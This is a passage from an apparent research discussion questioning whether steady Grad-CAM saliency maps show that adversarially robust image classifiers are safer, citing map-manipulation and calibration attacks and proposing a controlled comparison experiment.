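The attack removed about the same share of the distance between maps each time. More distance remains in the more robust networks, which is usually taken to mean that their maps are steadier, but their maps were further apart to begin with. Chen and colleagues also devised a training method that makes maps easier to manipulate without affecting how well the network resists attacks on its labels.

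An attack can also succeed while the Grad-CAM map stays nearly the same. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that change a network's confidence but not its predicted label. In ResNet-50 examples where the confidence changed by at least 10%, the Grad-CAM maps barely changed.

Where the bound by Boopathy and colleagues applies, steady maps can rule out an error only if they are the raw maps for both classes. Anyone with those maps also has the logits, which show directly whether there was an error.

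*On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses saliency maps to perturb images during training and reports that better maps tend to give more robust networks, but that the method works less well when these perturbations stop resembling adversarial ones. The maps therefore seem to help by producing perturbations similar to those of an attack. This doesn't mean that a network with steady maps is safer.

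Researchers need to test directly whether adversarial training also makes Grad-CAM maps steadier. They could attack normally and adversarially trained copies of a network and compare each copy's maps for the true class before and after the attack, using only images whose predicted label does not change in either copy. Otherwise, the adversarially trained copy's maps could look steadier merely because its predictions changed less often.
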